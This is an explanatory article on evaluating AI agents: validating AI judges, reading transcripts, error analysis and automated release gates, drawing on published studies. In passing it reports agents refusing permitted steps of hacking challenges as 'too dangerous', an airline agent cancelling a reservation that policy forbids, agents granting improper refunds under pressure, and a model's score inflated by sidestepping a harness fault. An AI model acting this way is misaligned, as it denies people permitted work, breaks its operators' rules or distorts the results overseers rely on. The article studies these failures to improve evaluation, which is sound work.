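A judge with a different rubric did better than the satisfaction judge. It was given the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, which the satisfaction judge was not, and its instructions put policy and task completion first. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 32.7% of those the satisfaction judge accepted and 40.2% of all conversations in that part of the study.

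The better judge also ranked the 25 agents in nearly the same order as the benchmark (a correlation of 0.94). But when two agents' success rates were within 10 points of each other, it rated the worse one higher in 27 of 87 pairs, or 31%. For pairs further apart, the figure was under 1%. Some of the errors on close pairs probably come from noise in the benchmark's success rates, which had standard errors of 3 to 6 points. Even so, the judge was least reliable when agents were similar, and most release decisions are between two similar versions.

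### Checking the moment of change

Im used the same benchmark to compare graders directly. In one of his examples, a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels the reservation anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The AI judge passes the agent, but the benchmark's own database check, called native scoring, fails it.

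The study covered 2,160 conversations from 90 tasks. Besides native scoring, Im used an AI judge that read the transcript, the same judge with the policy document added, and a simple commit check written in code. The commit check compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. Two annotators also labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any grader's verdict.

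When the judge graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of conversations, so its consistency was not a sign of accuracy. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that native scoring failed. Compared with the human labels, these figures suggest that the judge passed about 97% of successes and 92% of failures. Because those two rates are so close, the correction formula would multiply any error in the observed pass rate by more than 20.

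The main judge was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, so Im also tried stronger models on the 120 labelled conversations. The table shows how the graders handled the 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change and the 55 in which it had done everything right.

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
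| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Commit check | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy document made almost no difference to the weaker judge, but it made the stronger one so strict that it failed most of the correct conversations. A judge with a policy-focused rubric had been useful in the Amazon study, so a team can't assume that adding the policy will help or hurt. The team has to measure the two error rates again after every change to the judge's model or prompt.

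The commit check got a perfect score on forbidden changes partly because the definition favored it. Im counted a change as forbidden when the annotators judged the decision wrong and the task called for no change, and the check tests exactly that second condition. The check also had information that the judges lacked. It caught only 24 of the 53 conversations where the annotators found something wrong with the agent's decision to make or withhold a change. In 25 of the conversations it missed, a change was due but the agent got the content or timing wrong, for example by refunding the wrong amount.

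The check is still worth having because it costs almost nothing to run and catches errors that the judges often missed. A support team would have to specify when each type of request should lead to a database change. That is much less work than writing the correct final database for every task, though it becomes harder when the answer depends on the details of a booking.

Im also found a fault that could affect any AI grader. Some agents in the study had a second model that reviewed each change before it went through. In one conversation, this reviewer rejected a legitimate order change five times, mostly because it found nothing confirming the order's status. The status appeared at character 950 of a database reply, but the software passed only the first 800 characters to the reviewer. Engineers should check exactly what text a judge received before concluding that its reasoning was at fault.

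### Too lenient and too harsh

Fin has faced both risks. The AI judge was right about the false refund promises that led Fin to block the 2024 release. A more lenient judge would have let the release through, and the company says it would then have shipped a worse agent.

Fin's "guidance judges", which assess whether the agent follows each business's instructions, erred in the opposite direction by being too strict. When people labelled a sample of conversations, they found that the agent followed the spirit of the rules much better than the judges' verdicts implied. Fin says that without this labelling it would have kept blocking good changes.

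An AI judge that is too harsh is harder to notice than one that is too lenient. Customers may complain if a bad version ships, but they never see a good version that the judge wrongly blocked. A team that reviews only the conversations its judge passed won't find these errors, so people also need to review a sample of the rejected conversations.

### Several judges, and when to ask a person

Teams often add more judges to catch what one judge misses. Fin combines models from different families to detect hallucinations and sometimes calibrates the combination against human labels. Using different families also helps with a known bias, in which a judge favours agents built on models from its own family. In the Amazon study, Claude Opus 4.8 favoured agents built on Claude models by 0.75 points more than GPT-5.5 did, on a seven-point scale.

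But judges from different companies still tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. A panel of k judges is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to 2.2 votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel.

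These were short language puzzles, many chosen because people disagree about them, so the exact figures may not apply to agents, but the Amazon study supports the same conclusion. Averaging four judges left the error rate on close pairs unchanged at 31%. Declining to choose when the difference in scores was within the noise cut the error rate to about 15% on the remaining pairs, but left more than half of the close pairs undecided. Someone has to settle those another way, such as by running more trials or reading the transcripts.

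Disagreement between judges is also a reason to involve a person. Fin treats it as a sign that either the answer is borderline or the judges are confused. Reducing the disagreement automatically may not bring the judges closer to human opinion. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most, without human labels. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed with each other more, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and casual dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. If judges split over whether a late refund request deserves an exception, the rubric probably doesn't cover the case, and only someone responsible for the refund policy can decide it.

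Unanimous verdicts need some checking too. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on about 9% of those. People who reviewed only split verdicts would miss these errors, and reviewing every split verdict would have meant checking about two thirds of the items. A workable compromise is to have people review the most evenly split verdicts, a random sample of the unanimous ones, and any conversation in which the agent made a consequential change that the commit check did not expect.

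## Reading transcripts and turning failures into fixes

A validated judge can count failures reasonably well, but someone has to read transcripts to find out why they happened. Reading can also show that the score itself was wrong, so Anthropic doesn't take its own scores at face value until someone has read transcripts.

### Scores that changed after someone looked

In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data behind a scientific paper and has to reproduce the results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on it in late 2025, and within about two weeks the same model's score had risen to 95%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's developers, explains the rise. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, replaced their harness with Claude Code, which raised the score to 78%. He also found errors in the grading, and correcting them brought the score to 95%.

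The benchmark's developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range calculated from those runs. When all three runs gave the same result, the range was a single number, so the grader rejected answers that differed only in rounding. In Anthropic's example, an agent answered 96.12 when the grader expected 96.124991. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one interpretation. The developers checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks by hand and marked them correct, then removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. These faults were hard to see when the benchmark was new, because the best agents scored only about 20% and rarely got far enough to trigger them.

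About two thirds of the rise came from the harness. This part is more worrying for a release owner, because a team that tests a new model only in a harness tuned for the old one could easily reject a better model. In the developers' original harness, Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.1, which scored 51%. In Claude Code, Opus 4.1 fell to 42%. The developers don't know why the two models responded so differently. Comparing the 95% with other agents' scores also needs care, because the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows a hand-checked score only for that run, and the same checking might raise other agents' scores.

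Scores can also be too high. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, published by Arize, which sells evaluation software, recounts a case that Marius Buleandra of Anthropic described in a conference talk. A newer model he was testing appeared to beat its predecessor by nine points on data-analysis tasks. Before reporting this to Anthropic's researchers, he read the transcripts and noticed that the newer model kept adding LIMIT clauses to its database queries, which cap the number of rows a query returns. This happened to avoid a fault in the harness, and much of the gain disappeared when he fixed the fault. Arize doesn't say how much remained. If the model added the clauses consistently, more trials would not have exposed the problem.

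*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports another inflated result. An agent included in τ-bench's official code had real benchmark tasks among the examples in its prompt. The researchers discovered this only after they finished evaluating the agent.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used transcripts from 13 models to check all 50 of τ-bench's airline tasks. They began with tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. AI judges then flagged verdicts that looked wrong, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 tasks. The expected answer contradicted the airline's policy in nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or grading had errors in eight. Removing those tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

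This means the agents averaged less than 2% on the discarded tasks. Dropping tasks that every agent fails always raises the average, so the higher figure is a correction only if each of those tasks was faulty. If a team discards tasks just because its agent fails them, it hides real failures.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better-built tests wouldn't replace reading transcripts, because designers can't foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. They also respond to the objection that reading long transcripts is expensive and that AI judges used for the job need checking themselves. They say that spotting a particular behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than doing the task, and that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than additional runs. The LIMIT episode supports the last claim.

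### Choosing which transcripts to read

Error analysis means reading transcripts, grouping the failures and counting them. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, suggest reviewing about 100 varied transcripts. They recommend that a person annotate at least the first 30 before looking at an AI model's suggestions, and continue until new transcripts stop revealing new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) starts with about 50 failing transcripts instead. This collects failures faster, but a team that reads only the trials its graders rejected will never see the failures they passed by mistake.

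Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide led by the UK AI Security Institute, list other transcripts that deserve attention:

- tasks whose results vary a lot between trials
- scores just above or below the threshold
- runs that hit a time or token limit, or got an error from a tool
- successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut

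They also recommend reading extra examples of anything rare but serious. If 5% of conversations involve a mental health crisis, those conversations should make up more than 5% of the sample. The team then has to remember that its counts no longer show how common each problem is.

*How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) suggests reading at least 100 fresh transcripts after any significant change and 10 to 20 a week between reviews, which typically take place every two to four weeks.

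### From notes to counts

The reader, who should be a domain expert, writes a short free-form note on each transcript. Husain and Shankar advise beginners to record the first thing that went wrong, because an early mistake often causes later ones. The reader then sorts the notes into groups and counts them. In OpenAI's example, an apartment rental assistant offers a tour at an unavailable time and, in another conversation, fails to cancel the old appointment when rescheduling. Both failures go under tour scheduling, which might account for 35% of all failures, compared with 10% for formatting.

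Groups like these describe what a failure looks like, which may not match what caused it. For example, OpenAI's formatting group includes both a broken link to a floor plan and a list of amenities that ran into one block of text. Fixing the list probably requires changing the prompt, but the link may have come from out-of-date records.

In the hypothetical case of the support agent whose candidate version did worse on refunds, the team runs the 100 refund tasks five times each, and the graders pass 420 of the 500 trials (84%). A support specialist reads all 80 failed transcripts and 42 of the passing ones, or one in ten.

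Of the 80 rejected trials, 18 failed because the test payment service timed out. In 10 more, the agent gave store credit, which the policy allows, but the grader accepted only a cash refund. The agent made a real mistake in the other 52. It passed the customer to human staff unnecessarily in 30, refused a valid refund in 14, and refunded the wrong order in 8.

The specialist also finds a wrong-order refund among the 42 passed transcripts. The customer's two orders had cost the same, and the grader checked only the amount. One case in a 10% sample suggests about ten among all 420 passed trials, but the 95% interval runs from one to about 50. So an engineer writes a check that compares order numbers and runs it on all 420. It finds 12 wrong-order refunds, which brings the total to 20.

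| What happened | Trials | Cause | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless handoff to staff | 30 | Prompt | $5 | $150 |
| Wrong order refunded | 20 | Order-lookup tool | $60 | $1,200 |
| Valid refund refused | 14 | Retrieval | $20 | $280 |
| Payment service timed out | 18 | Test environment | none | none |
| Valid store credit rejected | 10 | Grader | none | none |

The handoffs are more common, but the team would start with the wrong-order refunds because they cost eight times as much in total. The costs are guesses, but wrong-order refunds would still come first if each cost only $20.

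Some failures, such as showing one customer another's address, are too serious to rank by multiplying frequency and cost. Success rates can also hide differences in how serious agents' failures are. Kirgis and colleagues looked at tasks in which a simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

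After the team leaves out the time-outs and corrects the grader's mistakes, the candidate has 418 successes in 482 trials, or 87%. The team can't compare this with the current version's score until it has gone through that version's transcripts and made the same corrections.

### Finding the cause

When an ordinary program fails, a programmer reproduces the failure, steps through the code and can usually trace the failure to one line. Teams with many bugs also do triage, ranking them by severity and frequency. Triage works much the same way for agents, but tracing is harder. When an agent refunds the wrong order, the decision comes from the model, the prompt, the retrieved documents and the tool results together rather than from a single line of code, and the agent may decide correctly the next time.

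Even identifying the step at which a run went wrong is difficult. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models transcripts of failed runs and asked for the earliest step that caused the failure. The best model was right 52% of the time on short transcripts, which averaged nine steps, and the best result on longer ones, which averaged 29 steps, was 39%. These percentages are rough because the test sets appear to have contained only 63 and 28 transcripts. The runs came from multi-agent systems, and naming the agent at fault was easier than finding the step, with a best result of 82% on the long transcripts. A model's diagnosis may be a useful hint about where to look even when it picks the wrong step.

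*How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* recommends counting failures by the two steps they occur between. In its example, 12 failures happened between writing a database query and running it, and only two at another transition. These counts show where to look first, but not what caused the failures.

Dubois and colleagues advise dealing with problems in the test environment before drawing conclusions about the agent. Kirgis and colleagues cite benchmarks in which tool errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks. Once the environment problems are dealt with, an engineer can look for the cause of the remaining failures by replacing one part at a time with something known to be right. In the refund example, the transcripts of refused refunds show that the agent had retrieved last year's policy, so the engineer puts the current policy directly into the prompt and reruns the tasks. If the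 agent now approves the refunds, retrieval was at fault, but if it still refuses them, the prompt or the model is the more likely cause. For the handoffs, the engineer removes a recently added sentence about being careful with refunds, and the handoffs mostly stop. When an agent keeps failing with the right documents, working tools and clear instructions, it is worth trying a stronger model.

An agent may also fail a task because it is unwilling to do it. Dubois and colleagues ran agents on a set of hacking challenges and got unexpectedly low scores. In several transcripts, the agent had refused a key step, often calling it "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A search for words like "sorry" found some of these refusals but missed others, because the models phrased them in many ways. Better tools would not have fixed this problem, though someone who saw only the scores might have tried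 them.

### Changing one thing and keeping the test

The wrong-order refunds happen because the lookup tool lists a customer's orders without dates, so the agent can't tell which one the customer placed last week. The team adds the dates and changes nothing else.

The 20 failures came from 30 attempts at six tasks. Testing only the repaired version on those tasks would probably overstate the repair's effect, because the team chose them for their failures, and some of those failures happened by chance and would not recur even without the repair. The team therefore runs both versions on the six tasks. The old version fails 18 of 30 trials and the repaired one fails 3. The team then reruns the full suite, since a repair can cause new failures elsewhere.

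All three remaining failures come from one task, which stays in the capability suite. The other five tasks move to the regression suite once further trials confirm that the agent passes them reliably. Programmers also turn bugs into permanent tests, but they can usually confirm a fix with a single run. *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* advises using the simplest test that still fails, which here could be a single message from a customer with two orders.

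New tasks should also cover the opposite mistake. If the team adds only tasks in which a handoff is unnecessary, it may end up with an agent that never hands anyone over. Anthropic faced this problem with web search in its Claude app. It wrote tasks in which the model should search, such as finding the weather, and others in which it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

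*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in a working product. The agent drafted 7,000 tax returns in one season for a network of more than 30 accounting firms. The software recorded what the agent proposed, what the accountant changed and what the firm filed. An accountant might have changed an entry out of preference or carried a figure over from the previous year, even when the agent wasn't wrong, so the developers grouped the changes and reviewed them before treating any as failures. One recurring failure was a missing entry for the number of days a property had been rented out. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, looked for the cause and proposed a fix. It then reran the tests for that failure and a broader regression suite, and engineers decided what to ship.

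At launch, a quarter of the returns had at least 75% of their fields correct, and six weeks later 86% did. These are the developers' own figures, with no comparison group, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the loop. The rental-property forms took about six weeks and a lot of engineers' time to reach 90% precision (the share of extracted entries that were right) and 90% recall (the share of required entries that the agent found).

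### Findings that lead nowhere

Many teams never get as far as a fix, as van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues found in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), presented at CHI, the main human-computer interaction conference. Between February and May 2025, they interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. The interviewees worked in research, design, software engineering, data science and marketing, at employers ranging from companies with fewer than five people to the Fortune 500. The interviews covered how people evaluated their products, what made this hard and how their organisations affected it. Two researchers independently labelled the themes in three interviews, agreed on a shared list of labels and then divided up the rest. The study identified ten practices.

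| Practice | People (of 19) | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 | Trying the product to see where it breaks |
| User feedback | 17 | Thumbs up or down, interviews, watching people use it |
| Expert evaluation | 15 | Repeated reviews by lawyers, designers and other specialists |
| Automated tests | 13 | Leaderboards, older text metrics, AI judges |
| Extracting criteria | 14 | Turning "useful" into "saves money or improves quality" |
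| Choosing metrics | 14 | Picking measures that the team can explain and act on |
| Building toolkits | 11 | Making one-off checks reusable |
| Alignment | 13 | Workshops to agree on what to measure |
| Documentation | 6 | Recording definitions, prompts and decisions |
| Advocacy | 10 | Arguing for time and money to evaluate |

Only three people used AI judges. Van der Maden and colleagues think the informal checks are necessary because models are unpredictable, while earlier researchers treated heavy manual testing as a problem to solve.

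Seventeen of the 19 described having evaluation results that they could not turn into improvements, a problem the researchers call the "results-actionability gap". Sometimes the feedback was only an overall impression. One tester found a chatbot patronising, and the team believed her, but they could not tell from that whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. In other cases the team had a precise score but could not trace its cause, which one participant said makes a 4.6 out of ten very hard to improve on. Some teams gave up and rebuilt the whole product, and others released it with known faults.

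One participant's team measured "groundedness", or how well the source documents supported the answers. When she asked what would happen if the score was 0.5, the best answer she got was that the team would monitor trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Better diagnosis would not have helped her, because the team had never decided what to do about a bad score.

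The researchers suggest three remedies. First, teams should plan the evaluation while designing the product, writing down how each component is likely to fail, how they would notice and what they could adjust. One participant listed the events he wanted to prevent, turned them into requirements and wrote tests for each one, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had broken. Second, teams should keep a shared log of what they observe, meet regularly to discuss it and ask experts to explain why an output is wrong. Third, they should change one variable at a time and record the date, the effect and whether they kept the change.

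The study did not test these suggestions, which come from earlier research and from what some participants said had worked. Changing one variable at a time may also miss problems caused by several variables together, such as those one participant attributed to "the combination of these six things".

The study is also limited because it relied on people's own descriptions of their work, and recruiting through professional networks probably favoured people who already cared about evaluation. Most of the products answered questions from documents, summarised text or held conversations, and were not agents in the sense used here. The gap could be narrower for agents, because a database can show exactly what an agent did wrong, or wider, because a long run has many more steps where the cause might lie.

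### Who should own the tests

A test suite needs constant repair, so someone has to be responsible for it. Under Anthropic's division of the work, a central team handles the infrastructure, and product teams and domain experts handle most of the tasks. This makes sense given the faults described above. Engineers who maintain infrastructure for many products are well placed to notice a payment service that times out or files left over from earlier trials, but they are less likely to know that store credit is an acceptable refund. Anthropic wants product teams to treat work on the test suite as routine, like maintaining unit tests.

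Husain and Shankar prefer to have one domain expert, a "benevolent dictator", read and label the transcripts. This keeps the standard consistent. A second expert can independently label a sample, for example when validating a judge, but the first makes the final decision.

Ownership of the test suite matters most when someone wants to change a task after seeing the results. In the CORE-Bench case, the person who reported the grading errors worked for the company whose model would score higher if they were fixed. The benchmark's developers spent three days validating his findings before they announced the new score. A product team can use the same arrangement. Anyone can report a faulty task, including the engineers whose version failed it, but the suite's owner decides whether to change it and then regrades both versions under the new rule.

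## Automatic release gates

A team that changes its agent several times a day can't hold a meeting about every version, so it may write the release decision as a rule that software applies. An agent fails some tests in almost any long test run, so the rule can't require every test to pass, and someone has to choose thresholds instead.

### Promote, hold or reject

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, sets out one such rule in full. The agent answered questions about marketing data and was in use inside a company, before any launch to customers. Each time a programmer merged a change, software put a bank of test questions to the new build and calculated five measures:

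- task success, the share of cases with a substantive answer and no detected fault
- context preservation, the share of multi-turn research conversations in which the agent kept track of what came before
- response time, measured as the time within which 95% of answers arrived
- safety, the share of safety tests passed, such as refusing to reveal a secret key
- evidence coverage, the share of answers based on retrieved documents that cited a source

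The gate promotes a build if every measure meets its threshold and rejects it if any measure falls below 70% of its threshold. It holds any other build for the engineering team to resolve by hand. Maiorano calls a rejection a "rollback", although the build has not reached customers. The table shows how the rule applies to two invented builds.

| Measure | Threshold | Rejection line | Build A | Build B |
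|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 80% | 56% | 93% | 98% |
| Context preservation | 90% | 63% | 98% | 100% |
| Response time | under 15 s | not stated | 11 s | 9 s |
| Safety | 95% | 66.5% | 94% | 97% |
| Evidence coverage | 80% | 56% | 90% | 55% |
| Decision | | | Hold | Reject |

Build A misses the safety threshold by one point, so it is held for the engineers to review. Build B does better than Build A on everything except evidence coverage, but it is rejected because its coverage, 55%, is just below the rejection threshold. At 56%, it would also have been held.

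The 70% line suits some measures better than others. An agent that fails a third of its safety tests scores 67%, and this rule would only hold it rather than reject it. A team could base the line on failures instead, for example by rejecting any build with more than twice the permitted number. That would put the safety line at 90%.

The pseudocode published with the study also has a bug. It treats a low number as bad for every measure, including response time. As written, it would reject Build B for its response time of 9 seconds but accept a response time of 30 seconds. The real gate must have worked differently, because it promoted a build that answered in 8 seconds, but the bug shows that a gate's code needs tests too.

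### What the gate decided

The gate ran 38 times in four weeks, over more than 20 internal releases. The main test bank grew from 59 to 133 cases as the team added edge cases and new attacks, and a few runs used smaller sets. A typical run took about seven minutes. The gate promoted 36 builds, held none and rejected two.

A conventional build server stops on any failed test, so it would have blocked nearly all of the 38 runs and been useless as a release gate here. Only two runs had perfect scores on task success, context, safety and evidence, and both were short runs of 13 cases.

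The two rejected builds, the first two in the series, each had 100% task success but only 50% evidence coverage. Maiorano calls them severe regressions and says that an ablation confirmed this. The ablation reapplied the rule to the same 38 runs with some measures left out, and without evidence coverage the rule promoted both builds. This shows that evidence coverage caused the rejections, but not that the rejections were right, since the builds were counted as severe failures only because the full gate had rejected them.

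Maiorano reports no other confirmation, such as a reviewer who examined the two builds or a user who complained about them. No promoted build led to a rollback in later runs, but that result also comes from the gate. An analytics assistant that cites its sources only half the time may well be unfit to release, but the results table gives percentages without the number of cases, and 50% of a handful of cases would be weak evidence.

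The other four measures never affected a decision. Context preservation was 100% in every run. Safety was exactly 97.0% in 18 of the first 20 runs, probably because the same cases failed each time, since random failures would have varied more. Because the gate never held a release, the study provides no evidence of how well people handle a hold.

Maiorano also checked the gate's verdicts on individual cases by having two people and an AI judge grade 60 answers without seeing those verdicts. The gate had passed 40 of the answers and failed 20. The AI judge agreed with the gate on 63% of answers, a kappa of 0.13, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement between the gate and each person was also low, with kappas of 0.17 and 0, although the two people agreed with each other on 83% of answers (a kappa of 0.36).

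Maiorano attributes the disagreement to the gate and the graders having assessed different things. Of the 20 answers that the gate failed, 16 had taken too long, which nobody can tell from the text. That is a fair defence of the failures, but it doesn't explain why the graders rejected some answers that the gate passed. The AI judge rejected 9 of those 40 for faults such as invented product features and replies that broke off, and the published agreement figures imply that the two human graders rejected 6 and 4. If 10 to 15% of passes were really failures, the average task success should have been about 83% to 88% instead of 98%, which is still above the 80% threshold but by a much smaller margin.

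All of this comes from one author's study of a system his own team built. He set the thresholds from that system's earlier results and expects other teams to choose their own. For healthcare, he suggests a safety threshold of at least 99%. He set the task success threshold 12 to 15 points below the system's usual level so that harder tests wouldn't stop every build, but this also means a build could lose 12 points of task success and still pass.

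*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026), a follow-up on the same system, covers 83 runs of the gate between February and May 2026, with 29 holds and no rejections. By then the gate rejected a build only if its pass rate fell below 60%. Under that rule, the two builds from the first study would have been held, because all their tasks had succeeded.

The follow-up also tested builds on simulated users, each with a goal. Builds with higher task success at the gate did not help a larger share of these users reach their goals (correlation −0.14 across 21 pairs of runs). For example, the agent could correctly say which option had the highest score, but when the user asked it to apply that option, it only pointed to the settings page. Maiorano concludes that the two tests catch different faults. The example supports this, although a noisy test would also produce a low correlation.

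### What chance does at a threshold

If a gate requires a 95% pass rate on 40 safety tests, a version can fail two tests but not three. An agent with a true pass rate of 97% is above the threshold, but the gate will still hold it about 12% of the time. If the true rate is 90%, the agent fails twice as often as the threshold allows, yet it will get through about 22% of the time. These figures assume that tests pass or fail independently.

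| True pass rate | Chance of passing with 40 tests | Chance of passing with 400 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 97% | 88% | 99% |
| 95% | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 22% | under 0.1% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the gate required all 40 tests to pass, it would let the 90% agent through only 1.5% of the time, but it would hold the 97% agent 70% of the time. Reducing both errors requires more evidence. Even then, an agent whose true rate is right at the threshold will pass about half the time.

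Requiring several measures to pass makes false holds more common. If a good version has a 12% chance of missing each of five thresholds, and the misses are independent, the gate will hold it 47% of the time. If a team keeps adding measures, the gate may hold most good versions, and engineers who have seen many false holds will stop taking holds seriously.

Running the gate again until a version passes creates the opposite problem. In the follow-up study, simulated users had to succeed in at least 70% of about 108 scenarios. The team ran this test nine times on May 12, 2026. The first eight scores were between 57% and 69%, and the ninth was 70%, which earned the only "promote" in the 21 runs of the official suite. The nine scores averaged 63% and varied about as much as they would have by chance if nothing had changed. Maiorano credits the team's fixes for the improvement, and some of it may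 be real. But if every scenario had a 63% chance of success, a single run would reach 70% about 7% of the time, and at least one of nine runs would do so nearly half the time. Running the promoted version a second time would have been an easy way to check whether its score was due to chance.

A team can work out these error rates before it adopts a gate. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) does this for a system that rewrites its own harness and keeps a new version only if it scores higher than the current one, by any margin. The score gives 80% weight to average success and 20% to pass^4 (the chance that four trials all succeed), based on eight trials per task. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so a version that is truly 1 point better is accepted 81% of the time, and one that is 1.5 points worse is accepted 10% of the time.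 If the first candidate fails, the system tries one more. If both candidates are 1.5 points worse, the chance of accepting one of them is about 19%.

### Comparing with the current version

A fixed threshold shows whether a new version of an agent is good enough. To detect whether it is worse than the version in use, the gate has to compare the two.

Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, built a gate of this kind for a consulting firm whose clients use AI to answer questions from their own documents. The gate estimates the probability that the new version is more than 3 points worse than the current one. In the stricter of its two settings, it blocks the version if that probability is at least 80%, and sends the version to a person if the probability is at least 40% but below 80%. The researchers simulated each situation 1,000 times to compare the gate with a simple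 rule that promotes any version scoring no more than 3 points below the current one. The table gives the share of new versions promoted.

| True change | Simple rule, 50 cases | AGO gate, 50 cases | Simple rule, 200 cases | AGO gate, 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 38% | 35% | 29% | 22% |
| None | 68% | 61% | 82% | 76% |
| 5 points better | 90% | 85% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

The statistical gate let through slightly fewer bad versions but stopped more harmless ones. Using 200 cases instead of 50 made a bigger difference than the choice of rule. The gate treats the two runs as unrelated. It could probably do better with the same cases if it used a paired comparison, which Zeloni and colleagues leave for future work.

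*AgentDevel* (2026) bases its gate on "flips", the cases that passed before and fail now, because a new version can raise the average score while breaking things that used to work. This is the closest an agent's gate comes to the conventional rule that nothing may break. But many flips happen by chance, so the gate should rerun flipped cases several times on both versions before stopping a release. *AgentDevel* sets no universal limit on flips, so each team must decide how many to allow.

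### Which measures count, and for how much

*A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how Dropbox tests changes to Dash, a product that searches a company's files and answers questions about them. Dropbox sorts its measures into three groups according to what happens when a change fails them. A change that produces answers without citations fails outright. A change is also blocked if it misses a numerical limit, such as 95% of answers arriving within five seconds. Scores for tone and formatting appear on a dashboard but don't block changes. Dropbox runs about 150 test questions on each proposed change in under ten minutes, and uses larger test sets and stricter thresholds at later stages.

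Which of these groups a measure belongs in depends on the product and on how far the team can trust the measure. A bank might block a release over tone that Dropbox would only monitor. Zeloni and colleagues let an AI judge's score send a version to a person from the start, but let it block a release only after the team has validated the judge on labelled examples from the same client.

Some teams combine their measures into a single score, which means choosing weights. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) gives three sets of weights, for releases that prioritize cost, risk or speed. The last two columns of this table show invented scores for a careful version of an agent and a faster, cheaper one.

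| Measure | Cost first | Risk first | Speed first | Careful version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow success | 20% | 15% | 20% | 90 | 90 |
| Policy compliance | 20% | 25% | 15% | 100 | 85 |
| Faithfulness to sources | 15% | 20% | 15% | 95 | 75 |
| Finding the right documents | 15% | 15% | 10% | 85 | 85 |
| Cost | 20% | 10% | 10% | 60 | 80 |
| Response time | 10% | 15% | 30% | 60 | 90 |

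The careful version wins by 85.3 to 84.0 with the risk-first weights, but the fast version wins by 85.5 to 79.8 with the speed-first weights. The agents are the same in both comparisons, so the choice of weights determines which version wins.

A weighted total also lets speed make up for broken rules. The harness blocks any release that violates policy, whatever its total, so the fast version would not ship under any of the three sets. To test this, Maiorano deliberately worsened the prompts of a system that sorts support tickets. Removing key safety rules reduced policy compliance to zero, and the gate rejected the result. It also rejected a milder change that lowered compliance by about 2 points on 60 tickets, or roughly one ticket. All four changes tested were meant to be harmful, so the test doesn't show how often the gate would block a harmless one, but it probably would do so often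 because a difference of one ticket can trigger it.

### When a measurement is missing

When a test crashes or an AI judge returns text instead of a number, the readiness harness leaves out that measure, rescales the remaining weights, and lists the missing measure next to the score. A version can therefore score higher because a measure is missing. If the faithfulness test had crashed for the fast version, its risk-first score would have risen from 84.0 to 86.3, enough to beat the careful version.

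Zeloni and colleagues avoid this by adding a fourth decision, "not evaluable", to promote, review and block. A case with no results can never count as a pass, and a judge's score that is out of range sends the case to a person. Recording that score as zero would also be wrong, because it would look like a catastrophic answer. A gate can treat the "inconclusive" verdict from *AgentAssay* the same way. The person who receives the hold needs to know whether the agent did badly or the team failed to find out how it did.

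### Who handles a hold, and who can overrule the gate

Suppose Build A's 94% on safety came from 47 passes in 50 tests. The reviewer would start by reading the three failed transcripts and rerunning those tests on both Build A and the current version. If the agent gave one customer another customer's address, Build A should not ship, even if the failure is rare. If the grader wrongly failed a polite refusal, the team should correct the grader and score both versions again. If the current version fails the same three tests, Build A is no worse on them, but the current version may already have a safety problem.

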